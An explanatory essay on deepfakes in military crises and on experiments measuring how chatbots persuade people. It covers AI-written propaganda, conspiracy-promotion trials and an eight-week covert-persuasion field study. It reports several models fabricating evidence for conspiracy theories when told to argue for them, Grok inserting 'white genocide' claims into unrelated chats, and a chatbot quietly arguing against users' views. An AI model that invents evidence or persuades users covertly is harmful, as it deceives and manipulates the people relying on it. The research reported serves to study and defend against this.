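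Dumbacher (2025) begins *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* with the Soviet false alarm and argues that American nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the analyst Herb Lin argues that AI could make nuclear escalation more likely by spreading disinformation, overloading analysts and leaving less time for decisions, though his scenarios are hypothetical. A fake video would not by itself make radar show missiles, so the danger is probably greatest when a fake and a technical fault both indicate an attack, or when a fake has already convinced a leader that the enemy intends to attack.

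A fake can do harm even if people believe it only briefly. A guest on a Lawfare podcast suggested that people might believe one for 24 hours. That would be too short to break an alliance, but it might be long enough to start a riot or stop a convoy. People would believe a fake for longer if the person it impersonated could not respond. If Russia had cut Zelensky's communications in March 2022, or killed him, soldiers would have had far more trouble disproving the fake surrender video, especially in units that had also lost contact with their commanders.

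Brookings (2023) proposed that the United States set up a formal process for deciding when to use deepfakes against important targets, in which officials would weigh the benefits against the risks. One risk is that if other countries learn that Washington makes deepfakes, they will have less reason to believe it when it denies making one.

None of these defences helps if leaders want a reason to act, as with the planted quotations in Qatar and the forged Niger papers. A deepfake would give such leaders another pretext, but they may not need a forgery at all, because words alone already work fairly well. Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence* summarises a study of 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which leaders often described their own attacks as defence. Two groups of participants, of 252 and 312 people, readily believed these false accounts, and their support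 for the leaders rose.

### War games and experiments

In a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced military planners worked through a fictional crisis that included fake material made by Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection software. The planners also had detailed, verified reports showing no imminent threat. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that they repeatedly ignored those reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action because of it.

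Rauschenbach works for the company and does not say how many planners took part, how many ordered action, or what planners did without the video. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account, so it is not independent evidence. Players in an exercise know that the organisers have planned each event for a reason, so they may take a dramatic news report as a sign that the crisis has begun. They risk nothing by attacking an imaginary country, and it is unclear whether they could telephone anyone there. The exercise suggests that planners under time pressure can neglect verified reports, but it does not show how often they would in a real crisis.

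*Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes eight crisis exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran with nearly 150 people. Participants faced either an early confrontation with China or a more advanced one with North Korea and had to decide how to use new surveillance technology. The organisers were not testing fakes and did not design the exercises to produce measurable results.

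*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a survey experiment on international relations, gives a little evidence about how format affects people's reactions. Participants saw a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI images, a long text alone or a short text. The researchers expected the video to provoke the strongest feelings, but it did not. This agrees with earlier findings that video has little extra effect on attitudes. But the study tested a research method, not deception, and its participants were not military commanders.

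No published study appears to have randomly assigned some teams of officials to see a fake during a simulated crisis and compared their decisions with those of the other teams. Such a study would be expensive. Even if a fake video raised the share of teams that would attack from 20% with verified reports alone to 60%, researchers would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With five people per team, that is 230 participants, more than took part in all eight CSIS exercises combined. A third group that saw the same false claim in writing would show whether the video added anything, and a fourth that could telephone the other side would show how much a second channel helps.

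## Persuasion in conversation with AI, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot can produce different false evidence for each person, answer that person's objections, and continue for as long as the person keeps typing, whereas whoever forged the Zinoviev letter had to write one text that would convince every reader. A minister who suspects a fake can phone an embassy, but someone who doubts a chatbot's claim may ask the same chatbot about it, and a chatbot instructed to persuade can reply with another invented fact. Fact-checkers may never see any of this because the conversation is private.

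Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. A survey that a chatbot invents to win an argument is fabricated evidence, but a date it gets wrong by mistake is an error, like the misread intercepts in the Gulf of Tonkin. Most experiments count both as inaccurate claims, so their results apply only partly to deliberate fabrication.

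### Propaganda written by a machine

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether a language model could write persuasive propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles making the same points. These included claims that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria and that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border.

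A December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans found that 24.4% of people who had read nothing on a subject agreed with the propagandists' claim about it, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. These figures give persuasion rates of 25% and 30%, many times the rate for an American campaign advertisement. Survey experiments tend to produce high rates because all participants see the message and none hear a reply to it. Few people probably had a firm opinion about Saudi funding for the US-Mexico border wall, and Klapper had acknowledged in 1960 that the media could persuade people on such new subjects.

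A little human help closed the gap in persuasiveness between GPT-3's articles and the propagandists'. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. With better-written instructions and the most convincing of three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing how readers reacted, which a propagandist would have to guess.

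Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators had been copying articles from other sites almost word for word. In September 2023 they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a slant, and published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the site's busier earlier months. A survey experiment found that the site's articles were as persuasive after the switch as before.

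Most of these articles were padding that made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. The operators planted more than a dozen invented stories among them, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. AI probably helped the yacht story mainly by making its source look more credible.

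### What makes a chatbot persuasive

It was less clear whether a conversation would persuade people better than an article. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages changed people's views on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI was clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

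*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger test. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

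Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than reading a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points (52%). Argyle's study was smaller, so it could have missed a difference of this size.

The average conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points on the rating scale, which could mean that everyone agreed slightly more or that a few people changed their minds completely. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

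Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive, because if it were size, only rich companies and governments could afford the most persuasive models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would move a person furthest, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points. The effect of one model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

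The model's instructions also mattered. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to use stories helped less, and telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better instructions by as much as 27%. Both worked largely by making the model produce more factual claims, each of which added about 0.3 points.

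### More claims, and more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model with web access to check 466,769 of these claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on opinion | Change in the share of accurate claims |
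|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (freely available models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |

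The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Models that made more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to find 25 facts instead of 10 probably runs out of good ones and adds doubtful ones.

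In one part of the study, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts, but its share of false claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a determined liar could be.

### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on people's choice of candidate, which is harder to change. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about a third of which remained a month later. That is about twice the effect of one advertisement in 2016, equivalent to 1.25 points on such a scale, though the two ratings measured different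 things.

Chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than supporters, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In Massachusetts, where people discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. But only about 500 people took part there, according to Scientific American. The result fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more people when the ballot carries no party labels.

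The chatbots were told to stick to facts but still made false claims, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models have learned. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment could simply end the conversation.

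### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review which found that chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots could increase belief in conspiracy theories. This is the closest experiment to a test of fabricated evidence because the researchers let the models lie. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false.

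GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o shifted belief by about as much in each direction. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

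The table shows what happened when each model had instructions to argue for the theory.

| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
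| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two thirds. In about 15% of those conversations it did not argue for the theory, and belief fell sharply. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect. Lies may therefore have helped more here than in Hackenburg's experiments. A plausible reason is that a policy such as a carbon tax has good true arguments on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few, so someone arguing for it has more need of fabricated evidence.

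The experiments with and without this instruction recruited participants separately, so their results are not strictly comparable. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o sound more hesitant, which would have weakened its arguments even if listeners could not tell true claims from false ones. The models with the highest shares of false claims were not the most persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro's share was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, but it persuaded people less.

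A chatbot can also mislead without lying, by choosing facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out their context. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. The *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate headline about a doctor who died after vaccination misled people in the same way. Such cases are hard to fact-check because no single statement is false.

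Participants rated the chatbots that argued for the theories as more informative and more collaborative than those that argued against. This was probably because these chatbots were agreeing with something the participants half believed. Corrections still worked well. After GPT-4o with its safeguards removed had argued for a theory, a corrective conversation left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But a real manipulator would not provide such a correction, which came immediately and answered the specific false claims each person had read.

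Conversations against a theory changed what people were willing to say in public much more than conversations in favour of one did. In the experiment with the four newest models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After conversations against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Conversations in favour raised the share who would post in support by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. People seem more careful about repeating a doubtful claim than about believing it.

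GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so companies can build models that resist this use. The other three models tested complied in at least 88% of conversations.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI change what people do, which ratings on a scale do not show. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, those who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who talked with an AI about a neutral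 topic.

The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Another finding from the second experiment supports the result, though. Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to gain signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

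This may be because the two effects came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Inventing facts may therefore be a poor way to make people act, since sympathisers mainly need someone to ask them. Persuading someone to vote differently or refuse a vaccine could also be much harder than getting them to sign a petition, which takes only a minute or two.

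Chatbots can also persuade people to donate money. In a study described in Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, they were nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Participants in these experiments had already agreed to talk, whereas a doorstep canvasser first has to get the householder's attention.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

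A company that wanted to influence millions of people would more likely slant a chatbot those people already use. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but a subtler attempt might go undetected.

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks from August 2026, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot.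 At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. To gauge roughly what this would mean in a vote, Velez and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument moved that share by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

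Much of the gap comes from low exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the covert group, and in just 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers put an economic news story and some suggested questions about money on everyone's home page. Without these changes, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks.

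Limited exposure explains only part of the difference between the covert and open conversations. Being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side. Dividing the average effect by this share, as the persuasion rate does, gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among those who heard the argument. This is about twice the average effect but less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

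| Situation | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert argument, whole group | 0.034 |
| Covert argument, only people it reached | 0.068 |
| Covert argument, people it reached who had an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Slanted chatbot, with users paid to discuss the subject | 0.17 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The covert message was also much weaker. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The chatbot added them to replies on other topics, so users had little reason to think about them. Participants who had more than twice as many covert conversations as others were no more persuaded.

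Time also weakened the covert effect. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but could have measured the covert effect weeks after a participant saw the argument. The higher figure for people with a recent opening fits this explanation, although those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The fourth row comes from an earlier test in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. When people had to discuss the subject, the slanted chatbot had a clear effect, more than half of which remained three weeks later.

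Even participants who used the restrained version were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot correcting mistaken beliefs about economics persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased.

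### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested only one subject, basic income, over one summer. Few Americans have strong views on it, and the researchers chose it because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The effect would probably have been even smaller on a subject such as abortion, which appeared in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform. The researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which may have given the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them than ordinary use would.

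A determined company might do better by feeding its model biased sources or training it to persuade, although in Hackenburg's experiments such training added less than one point on average for commercial models. The chatbot in the field experiment was instructed to make an ordinary case for or against basic income rather than to invent evidence. The experiment therefore shows how rarely a hidden message gets through, but not what would happen if the message contained a shocking fabrication that users repeated to others.

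People who ask chatbots about politics are easier to reach, but there are few of them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that week were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. Velez and colleagues expect more opportunities for persuasion as people use chatbots more.

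### Warning people about the chatbot

Warnings may help when people do talk with a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice before they discussed housing policy or another political subject with a chatbot. The notice explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (plus or minus roughly 11 percentage points), a difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

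The notice did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, whereas general warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real videos too. But every chatbot in these studies was trying to change the participant's mind, so the experiments cannot show whether the notice would also make people ignore a chatbot that was correcting a false belief. Orchinik and Rand add that their topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is trying to change people's factual beliefs.
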